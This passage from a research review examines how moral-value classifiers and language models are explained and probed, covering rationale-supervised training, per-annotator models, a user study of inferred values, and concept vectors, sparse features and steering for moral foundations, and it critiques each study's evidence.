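$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{MSE}}$$

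In this formula, $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the error in the predicted labels. The penalty $\ell_{\text{MSE}}$ is the average squared difference between each word's attention weight and its human mark, which is 1 if the first expert marked the word and 0 if not. The penalty applies only to comments with moral content, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

The table shows the effect on BERTimbau, a BERT model for Brazilian Portuguese. The last two rows give the removal measures of faithfulness described earlier. Higher is better for comprehensiveness, and lower is better for sufficiency.

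| Measure | Hate speech, ordinary training | Hate speech, with rationales | Moral labels, ordinary training | Moral labels, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Token F1 with human rationales | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.725 | 0.966 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Sufficiency | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.056 |

Training the classifier on rationales barely changed its accuracy. On a test set of about 700 comments, it got about six more right for hate speech and two more for moral labels. (The paper's text gives the gain for hate speech as 0.0004, but its results imply 0.0085.) The explanations agreed more with people. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Comprehensiveness fell for hate speech, which Vargas and colleagues present as a sign of more concise explanations, but the drop means that removing the highlighted words changed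 the prediction less than before.

The rise in token F1 from 0.725 to 0.966 is weak evidence that a model has learned people's reasons for the moral labels. A multilingual BERT model with ordinary training also scored 0.966, although it got only 27% of the labels right. A model that gets most labels wrong can hardly have learned the reasons for them, so its high token F1 must come from something else, perhaps from highlighting most of a short comment.

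### Does the training change what the model uses?

Suppose someone trains a classifier of hurricane tweets to put its attention on "rescue" and "families", as a person would. The classifier could put all its final-layer attention on "rescue" and still base its care label on "#Sandy", because earlier layers may already have mixed information about the hashtag into the representation of "rescue". The highlighted words would look more like a person's choices, even though the classifier still relied on the hashtag.

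The results for hate speech are consistent with this worry. For the model trained with rationales, removing the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by only 0.15 on average. Vargas and colleagues also quote results for SHAP explanations of an ordinary BERTimbau classifier, tested on an earlier version of the corpus with rationales for hate speech. The SHAP highlights agreed less with people (a token F1 of 0.68), but removing them lowered the probability by 0.85. The highlights that agreed more with people therefore had much less effect on the output, though the comparison isn't clean because the human rationales and the number of highlighted words may differ.

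CHARM, the classifier that did well on unfamiliar datasets, uses human rationales more directly. Fu and Rizoiu trained one part of it on the MFTCXplain rationales to predict how likely a person is to mark each token. CHARM combines these predictions with its language model's attention weights, in a learned proportion, to set how much each token's representation contributes to the representation of the whole text. The predicted marks therefore affect the label as well as the display.

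Fu and Rizoiu compared CHARM with a version trained without rationales. With rationale training, token F1 with human rationales rose from 0.12 to 0.63, comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.25, and sufficiency improved from 0.20 to 0.02. The last two improvements suggest that CHARM uses the words it marks. They don't show which words the other version used, because it may have relied on words it didn't mark.

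Predictions on unfamiliar texts are more informative, because a change that affected only the highlights would not alter them. Rationale training raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.67 on the psychologists' vignettes, from 0.47 to 0.50 on rules of thumb from chatbot answers and from 0.53 to 0.54 on debate arguments, but made no difference on everyday rules of thumb. The training therefore changed how CHARM classifies some texts. It is less clear whether the human reasons were responsible, since extra training of any kind might help. Researchers could check this by moving the marks to random words in the same tweets and training again.

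A researcher could test this directly by adding an invented hashtag to most of the betrayal texts, training a classifier on human rationales that never mark the hashtag, and then inserting the hashtag into neutral texts. If the classifier labels these texts as betrayal, it has learned to reproduce people's reasons in its explanations without basing its labels on them.

Even if the training works as intended, the classifier learns the annotators' reasons. If an annotator doesn't know that a hashtag has become an accusation in a local protest, the training will push the classifier to ignore the hashtag.

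### People judging values inferred from their own chats

The writer of a text often knows things about its meaning that an annotator has to guess. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people judge what a language model had inferred about their values from their own conversations. This differs from labelling a text because it concerns what matters to a person overall, but it includes the person's own judgement, which annotation leaves out.

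The participants chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it 159 messages on average. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants also completed a questionnaire with 57 questions, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values. In an interview, they then judged three things the model had produced from their chats.

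The first was a map of the topics participants had discussed, with the model's reasoning and the messages behind each topic. Participants gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 to the statement that the map represented their values accurately.

The model also wrote answers in each participant's name to five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. It gave four answers to each question, and participants rated them without knowing how the model had produced them. The table gives their ratings, converted to a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me").

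| What the model based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| A random persona | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant | 35% |

The two control answers make this result much more useful because people may accept vague or agreeable statements as their own. The 51% for a random persona suggests that they do to some extent. Answers based on the chats did clearly better than that, but only slightly better than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire.

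Participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one based on the model's attempt to answer for them. They chose without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 preferred their own. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

After two hours of looking at explanations, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. This measures their beliefs, not the accuracy of the explanations. Yun and colleagues warn that persuasive explanations may have swayed the participants. The group was also small, ranged in age from 20 to 29, and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks.

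Participants could still check things that no annotator could. They knew what they had left out of the chats. One pointed out that a model given mostly information about her job will base its answers about her on that, although "my job is just a certain part of my life". Participants also knew how strongly they held a view, and could reject an answer that gave the right opinion too forcefully. The person who called everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" could say whether she had women's rights or the sanctity of life in mind.

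The writer of a text cannot say which words led a classifier to its label. A user can confirm that a quoted message exists and has the meaning given in the model's explanation, but only tests on the model can show that the message affected the result. The writer's account also does not settle every question about the text. If a post scorns outsiders as disloyal, readers can reasonably label it an appeal to loyalty even if the writer says it was a joke.

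### Annotators who disagree

Most studies train and test classifiers on one label per text, usually the one most annotators chose. Suppose four people read the invented tweet "They beat him and then charged HIM with resisting". Three label it harm because of "beat", and one labels it cheating because of "charged HIM". Using the majority label discards both the fourth person's label and the reason for it. If a classifier assigns cheating and its explanation highlights "charged HIM", both count as wrong, even though they match the label and reason of the fourth person, who may be the only one who had followed the case.

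In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus to train classifiers that predict each annotator's own label. They count 23 annotators in the corpus, although its makers describe 13. For each moral foundation, a classifier predicts whether a given annotator would label a tweet with the virtue, the vice or neither. BERT processes each tweet the same way for every annotator, and an added annotator layer adjusts the result for the individual.

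The simpler version of this layer adds three numbers per annotator, one for each possible answer. These 69 numbers form a table called a bias matrix, with a row for each of the 23 annotators and a column for each answer. Training keeps the average of each column close to zero, so a positive number means an annotator chooses that answer more readily than the average annotator.

In an invented example, BERT gives a tweet raw scores of 0.2 for care, 1.0 for harm and 1.2 for neither. Annotator A's biases for these labels are 0, +0.5 and −0.5, and annotator B's are 0, −0.5 and +0.5.

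| | Care | Harm | Neither | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Neither |
| Annotator A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Harm |
| Annotator B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Neither |

A researcher can read an annotator's tendencies from the matrix. In the published matrix, two annotators who had seen similar tweets both leaned towards harm and away from care. They differed on fairness, where one leaned towards "neither" and the other leaned away from it. So an annotator who is quick to see one moral foundation isn't necessarily quick to see another.

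The larger version gives each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the tweet, so it can predict different responses from two annotators to the same content. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, for predicting individual labels.

| Foundation | BERT without the layer | Bias matrix | Separate weights | Gain from separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
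| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Plain BERT has a disadvantage here because it gives one answer per tweet, so it can't match every annotator when they disagree. But the improvement over it shows that much of the disagreement is systematic, since a model can't learn to predict random mistakes. The gains were largest for purity and authority, which were also among the foundations annotators agreed on least.

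Annotators can disagree systematically without holding different moral views. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned matrix of annotator biases with a count of how often each annotator used each label, relative to the average, performance was about the same. They argue that the matrix contains additional structure, because its numbers differ from the counts, but that structure didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The matrix may mostly reflect that some people use moral labels more freely than others.

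The biases could also depend on which tweets each annotator saw, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. Someone who worked mainly on the hate-speech domain, where few tweets have a moral label, might therefore appear reluctant to use moral labels. Comparisons between annotators who labelled the same tweets are more reliable.

The bias matrix can represent annotator B's reluctance to see harm, but not that one person reacts to "beat" and another to "charged HIM". It adds the same amount to an annotator's score whatever the tweet contains, so that amount cancels out when a Shapley calculation compares the score with and without a word. On the scale of raw scores, every annotator therefore gets identical word attributions.

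The version with separate weights can express this difference. A researcher could compute attributions for each annotator's predicted label and compare them with the words that annotator marked. The Twitter corpus has labels but no rationales, so this would require a corpus in which several people had marked reasons for the same texts. HateBRMoralXplain and the Portuguese part of MFTCXplain each have two annotators, so a first comparison could use them.

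### One reference answer or several

One reason to use a single reference answer is practical. A social scientist who wants to know how often people appeal to fairness in a debate needs one count, not one per annotator. Ren and colleagues averaged their classifiers' predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single label. The bias matrix did about as well as ordinary BERT on the merged labels, but the version with separate weights did substantially worse, partly because it had to predict how annotators would label tweets from domains they had never worked on. That version also has to be given the annotator whose judgement it should predict, so it can't readily be used for a new reader.

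Some disagreements between annotators are also mistakes. When the Portuguese annotators of MFTCXplain discussed their disagreements, they found that some came from misunderstanding the task. A model that reproduced every individual label would reproduce such errors, and an explanation would get credit for matching one careless annotator. Merging labels from several annotators reduces this problem.

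However, a majority vote also removes differences that aren't mistakes, and its result depends on who the annotators are. Three outsiders will outvote one person who knows what a hashtag means to the protesters. This is a serious flaw for a classifier meant to recognise context-specific expressions, because the expressions that only insiders recognise are the most likely to disappear from the labels. Training on the merged labels then teaches the classifier to treat those expressions as meaningless, and testing on the same labels counts this as correct.

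A majority label is reasonable for counting how often a value appears in a large collection, provided that the annotators know the domain. For judging explanations, it is better to keep each person's label and rationale together and score the model against each person separately. These scores should then be compared with how well each person matches the others. If annotators overlap with one another by 0.59, a model that overlaps with them by 0.55 is close to human agreement. If they overlap by 0.90, a model that scores 0.55 has missed something nearly all of them see.

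Averaging over annotators can still hide a model's failure to learn local meanings. For example, a model that matches outsiders' reasons at 0.70 and insiders' at 0.20 may have a respectable average. Detecting this requires knowing the annotators' backgrounds. Annotators for both rationale corpora reported their backgrounds and political views, but one or two people per language are too few to separate the effect of background from individual habits.

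## Evidence from inside language models

Removal tests and human rationales both deal with particular words, so neither shows whether a model treats differently worded texts as cases of one value. For example, "It's so unfair!" and "They had NO RIGHT to do that" have no words in common. An attribution method might give the highest scores to "unfair" in the first and "NO RIGHT" in the second, whether the model has one general representation of cheating or has memorised two unrelated phrases. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and output. If both texts produce similar activations, and changing the shared pattern changes the label, the model probably has one representation of cheating and uses it.

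### Probes, concept vectors and sparse features

A transformer processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, which the next layer updates. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of this research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that texts expressing the concept lie further along it.

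A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. If a probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes with 2,049 adjustable numbers on 64 sentences each. A probe of that size can fit almost any labels on so few sentences, even random labels, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. There were 16 new sentences per moral foundation.

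A concept vector is a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf h_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf h_j$$

Here $A$ is a set of texts that express the value, $B$ is a set of contrast texts, and $\mathbf h_i$ is the list of activations for text $i$ at one layer, often at the last token. Researchers divide $\mathbf v$ by its length to get $\hat{\mathbf v}$, then score a new text by $\hat{\mathbf v}\cdot\mathbf h$, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

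Suppose activations consist of only two numbers. If the fairness texts average (5, 2) and the contrast texts average (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and one with (2, −1) scores 0.4.

The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If most of the fairness texts are about money and the contrast texts aren't, the vector also partly represents money.

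A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Xie and Al-Moubayed used on GPT-2, looks for directions without being told which concept to find. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features:

$$\mathbf h\approx\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. Most features have zero strength on any one token. One sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B represents 4,096 activations with about 131,000 features, of which about 64 are active per token. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one kind of content. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers read the texts that activate it most.

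Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. While the model processes a text, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations,

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha\hat{\mathbf v}$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the direction represents fairness and the model uses it, a positive $\alpha$ should make fairness count for more in the answer and a negative one should make it count for less.

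### Moral foundations in 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built concept vectors for 14 open language models and steered all of them. They used sparse autoencoders on only four, because few trained autoencoders were publicly available. The 14 were the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The base versions were trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions were then trained further to follow requests.

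The concept vectors came from one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates a moral foundation, for example by laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. Psychologists wrote the original scenarios, and GPT-5 mini generated more until each foundation had just over 200. A sixth set, in which people break social conventions, served as the contrast.

The researchers then used the vectors, without further training, to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. They measured how far the scores of posts with a given label were from those of comparison posts, in units of the spread within each group. Across all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and the AUC was above 0.55. Base models have had no instruction tuning, so the separation must come from their general training on text.

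These distances are small. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by about 94% at a distance of 0.16 and by 72% at 0.71. The foundations' median AUCs across base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. In Fu and Rizoiu's tests on the same Reddit corpus, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.80 with only a prompt. The posts were selected differently, but the gap suggests that the vectors capture only a small part of what a language model can recognise about values in real posts.

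The result for all 35 cases is also less surprising because Yu and colleagues reported each case at its best layer. They excluded layers where the labelled posts scored below the comparison posts, then chose the layer with the largest distance. Even a poor vector may point the right way in some of a model's dozens of layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, compared with 4% in the instruction-tuned version. Choosing the layer using half of the posts and measuring the distance on the other half would remove the advantage of picking the best layer.

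The paper describes the comparison posts both as posts without the label in question and as non-moral posts. If they were non-moral, a vector that detected any moral content would appear to detect each of the five foundations.

Distances between foundations are better evidence of separate representations. Loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart in all 14 models, even at the layer that separated them best. A model must distinguish loyalty from authority to tell whether "rebel" refers to betraying one's own group or defying a government. Purity was far from the other foundations in 12 of the models.

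Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether models have only a general moral detector. The study used three OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and, for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, 40 pairs of sentences written by a language model. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one on the same topic. The study compared the foundations' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.26 between foundations, compared with 0.013 between non-moral concepts tested in the same way. The six directions are therefore mostly distinct but share something, which could be moral content or just emotional charge.

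The two studies found different arrangements of the foundations. Care and purity were the most consistent pair in the OLMo models, while Yu and colleagues found both relatively isolated. The arrangement may depend on the models, the example texts or the method, so a single map of distances is weak evidence about how a model organises values.

### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models while the models answered a questionnaire about the five foundations. For each item, they averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They tried seven steering strengths, ranging from subtracting a vector one fifth as long as a typical activation list to adding a vector of the same length.

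In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. The size of the effect varied widely. Based on the published slopes, the strongest steering would raise the score by about 0.28 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.52 in the instruction-tuned Mistral, but by only 0.03 in the base Mistral.

Small changes to a smooth function usually have nearly linear effects, so a straight line is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers also chose the layer where the score rose most steeply, among those where a line fitted well. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which might also raise a score at some layer. They report each vector's effect only on its own foundation, so we don't know whether steering towards fairness leaves loyalty mostly unchanged, as it should if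 the model represents the two separately.

They did check that steering wasn't simply damaging the models. On a general knowledge exam, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points. (One of the 11 scored only 26% on the four-option questions before steering, so it had little to lose.)

They also steered four models with sparse features instead of whole vectors. For each foundation, they added together the ten features whose directions were closest to the concept vector. The features had at least as large an effect as the vector in 17 of 20 cases. Some of their effect may come from disturbing the model more, at least in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the features lowered the exam score by up to 3.45 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the vector.

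The individual features are more revealing than their combined effect. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the web texts that activated it most, and five reviewers checked the descriptions. The table shows a selection of features and their descriptions.

| Instruction-tuned model | Assigned foundation | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Care | Condemnation of bullying and abuse |
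| Qwen2.5 7B | Care | Descriptions of nutritious, low-calorie food |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Authority | Mentions of governments and national leaders |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authority | "Assistant" in roles and job titles |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fairness | The strength and quality of scientific evidence |

Some of these are plausible parts of a moral concept, but a mention of a national leader doesn't express respect for authority, and a low-calorie recipe doesn't express care. Features like these last two respond to topics that accompany a value, so they are the internal counterpart of surface cues. Because the researchers steered with all ten features at once, the results don't show whether the moral features or the topical ones changed the answers. Steering with each separately would show this.

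### Is this more than mimicry?

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models do more than mimic moral language. By mimicry they mean matching the patterns of moral text without a stable organisation of concepts behind it. But a model that had learned only which words and topics accompany care would also have a direction for them, and steering along it would change answers about care. A direction is therefore evidence against mimicry only if it works where those words and topics are missing.

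One safeguard is comparing the moral scenarios with scenarios about social conventions. All are single sentences in the same style, so the vectors shouldn't just detect bad behavior or text written by GPT-5 mini. Average lengths ranged from 12 to 15 words, and the moral scenarios were not consistently more negative in tone. In a survey, 39 people rated the generated scenarios about as wrong as the original ones.

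But that survey compared how wrong the actions seemed, not where they took place or who was involved. The published prompt for emotional harm instructed GPT-5 mini to use strangers and avoid authority roles. If the authority scenarios are full of bosses and teachers, the vectors could separate the two foundations by which characters appear in the scenarios.

The move from scenarios to Reddit posts is a stronger answer because people wrote the posts in their own words, so a quirk of GPT-5 mini's style is unlikely to separate them, though a difference in topic still could. Authority was the best-separated foundation, several authority features respond to governments, and part of the Reddit corpus comes from political forums. If most posts labelled authority come from those forums, a vector for politics would separate them from the rest. Comparing posts within one forum would test this.

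The questionnaire is the weakest part of the case, because its statements use much of the vocabulary that defines each foundation. A vector for words about caring could raise agreement with a statement about caring. To address this, Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Theory predicts that universalism and benevolence will rise, while tradition and conformity will fall. Of the 84 predictions (six for each model), 76% had the right sign.

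This is evidence of transfer to another theory of values, but it amounts to far fewer than 84 independent tests. One of the six outcomes is the average of universalism and benevolence, and even a slope of 0.001 counts as a success. If each model counts as one test, 10 of 14 got most of the signs right. Results were weaker on a question about political views, where only 4 of 14 models showed the predicted shift towards liberal answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise of a single question and partly to training that discourages models from stating political views. The Schwartz questionnaire also asks about values explicitly, so it doesn't test whether steering changes how a model reads a text that leaves the value unstated.

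Together, these results make it unlikely that the models merely repeat stock answers to moral questions. The models have internal directions that carry over weakly to unfamiliar posts and affect answers on two questionnaires. The experiments don't yet show whether these directions represent a concept of care or only the topics and words that usually accompany it, so they don't establish the claim that this is more than mimicry.

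### From abstract descriptions to concrete situations

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the vocabulary problem more directly by training probes on abstract descriptions of a value and testing them on stories. It covered six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, patriotism, courage, curiosity and less obvious ones such as rest.

1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated sentences. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words.
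2. GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value.
3. Linear probes learned to predict these ratings from a model's activations, using 90% of the explanations.
4. The probes scored the remaining explanations, descriptions of concrete events, and the models' comments on scenarios that involve a choice.

In all six models and all three kinds of text, each value's probe generally scored highest on texts about that value. On the event descriptions, the probes' scores also agreed well with ratings by three more advanced language models. The curiosity probe should score highly on a description of children who spend hours deciphering an old diary, even if nobody calls them curious. A model with a single representation of curiosity should show this kind of transfer.

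However, the abstract and concrete texts weren't completely separate. The sentences about each value had to contain its name, so the probes could learn to respond to that word and closely related ones. Some of the event texts also contain the name. For example, one says that a scientist's work was sustained "not by courage" but by her ego. For the choice scenarios, the model was prompted to analyse the content from the perspective of human values, which encourages the same abstract vocabulary as the training texts. Removing every test text that names the value or uses a near-synonym would give a much clearer result.

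Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions, then asked them whether a text related to a value or which of two actions they would take. Steering shifted the answers about events and choices but had no significant effect on the answers about abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the models.

A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about each abstract description, so steering had little room to change the answer. The researchers had removed the event and choice texts on which the unsteered model was too certain. A fair comparison would need abstract descriptions on which the model is just as uncertain as it is on the remaining event and choice texts.

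The published examples also raise doubts about what the steering changed. Without steering, Qwen3 8B answered that the text about the scientist was not related to courage. When steered towards courage, it answered that the text was related because it mentions courage. But the text mentions courage only to deny that it was involved. Steering led the model to call the text relevant without improving its interpretation of the text. A useful control would be to steer towards curiosity and ask about courage, to check whether steering simply produces more "yes" answers.

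The choice results have a similar weakness because they depend on which letter the model picks. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered "A" but quoted the text of option B. So a shift towards one letter is not always a shift towards the action it stands for.

### Ethical theories in the steps of an argument

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied a different kind of moral content, the ethical theories that language models draw on. They asked models to judge 1,200 everyday scenarios in four reasoning steps. Another language model read each step and divided 100 points among five theories, including duty-based ethics, utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences) and virtue ethics. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time.

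The researchers tested how well linear probes could predict the division of points from Llama 3.3 70B's and Qwen2.5 72B's activations at the end of each step. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual divisions are identical, and compared the probes with a baseline that predicts from the step number alone.

| Model | Best layer (of 81) | Probe's error | Baseline's error | Reduction |
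|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17 | 0.137 | 0.165 | 16.8% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the theory in use. However, 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's did almost as well as the best ones, so this information isn't specific to the best layers.

The probes read the activations just after the model had written the step. If the step contained "duty" or "consequences", the activations could reflect those words, and the scoring model had probably based its points on them too. A probe could then succeed even if the activations represented nothing about an ethical theory beyond its vocabulary.

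The labels are also less certain than they appear. Human annotators divided the points much as the scoring model did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.859. But an even division, with 20 points for each theory, has a similarity of 0.82 to a division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Since the points were usually spread widely, a careless annotator would often score well on this measure.

To steer the models, Huang and colleagues used the average difference between arguments that kept to one ethical theory and arguments that switched. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. With steering, this advantage rose from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so steering may not have caused either change. The study shows that information about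 ethical theories can be read from these models, but not that the models use it to reach their judgements.

### The comparison across domains that is missing

All four studies concern values in general. Yu and colleagues pool posts from different Reddit forums, Zhang and colleagues pool news, encyclopedia articles and invented stories, and the other two use sentences or scenarios not tied to a particular debate. None compares a model's representations of the same value in two domains, so none can show whether a model has learned a context-specific expression. All four also test language models that complete text or answer questions, although the same methods would work on a BERT classifier trained to label tweets.

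In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter each have more than 500 tweets labelled cheating, which is enough for a first comparison. Using one language model, a researcher could build a cheating vector for each domain by contrasting these tweets with nonmoral tweets from the same domain, so that the topic largely cancels out. As with Tomea's distances, the researcher would need a baseline to interpret the similarity between the two vectors, and could get one by comparing vectors built from random halves of the same domain. If the two domains' vectors are about as similar as those from two halves of one domain, the model represents cheating in much the same way in both domains.

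A second experiment could test a single expression, such as Freddie Gray's name. A researcher could replace his name with an unknown man's in otherwise neutral sentences and measure how far the activations move along a cheating vector built from tweets that never mention Gray. The researcher could then remove that difference from the activations for the original sentences and check whether the model becomes less likely to label them as cheating.

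If removing the representation of "unfair" changes the label, the model connects the name to that representation and uses the connection. If the label stays the same, the name affects it in another way, perhaps through a surface cue or a separate representation of the local meaning. Repeating the test with earlier posts from each movement in the prompt would show whether the connection depends on the debate.

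Even a clear connection would not prove that the model had learned what the name means to protesters. A language model that never saw the corpus's labels can't have learned the connection from accidents of labelling, but it could still have learned only that the name appears near reports of police violence. To rule this out, people who followed the protests would have to separate the sentences that use the name as an accusation from those that use it only to identify him. A model that had learned the local expression should place the accusations further along the cheating vector than the other sentences.
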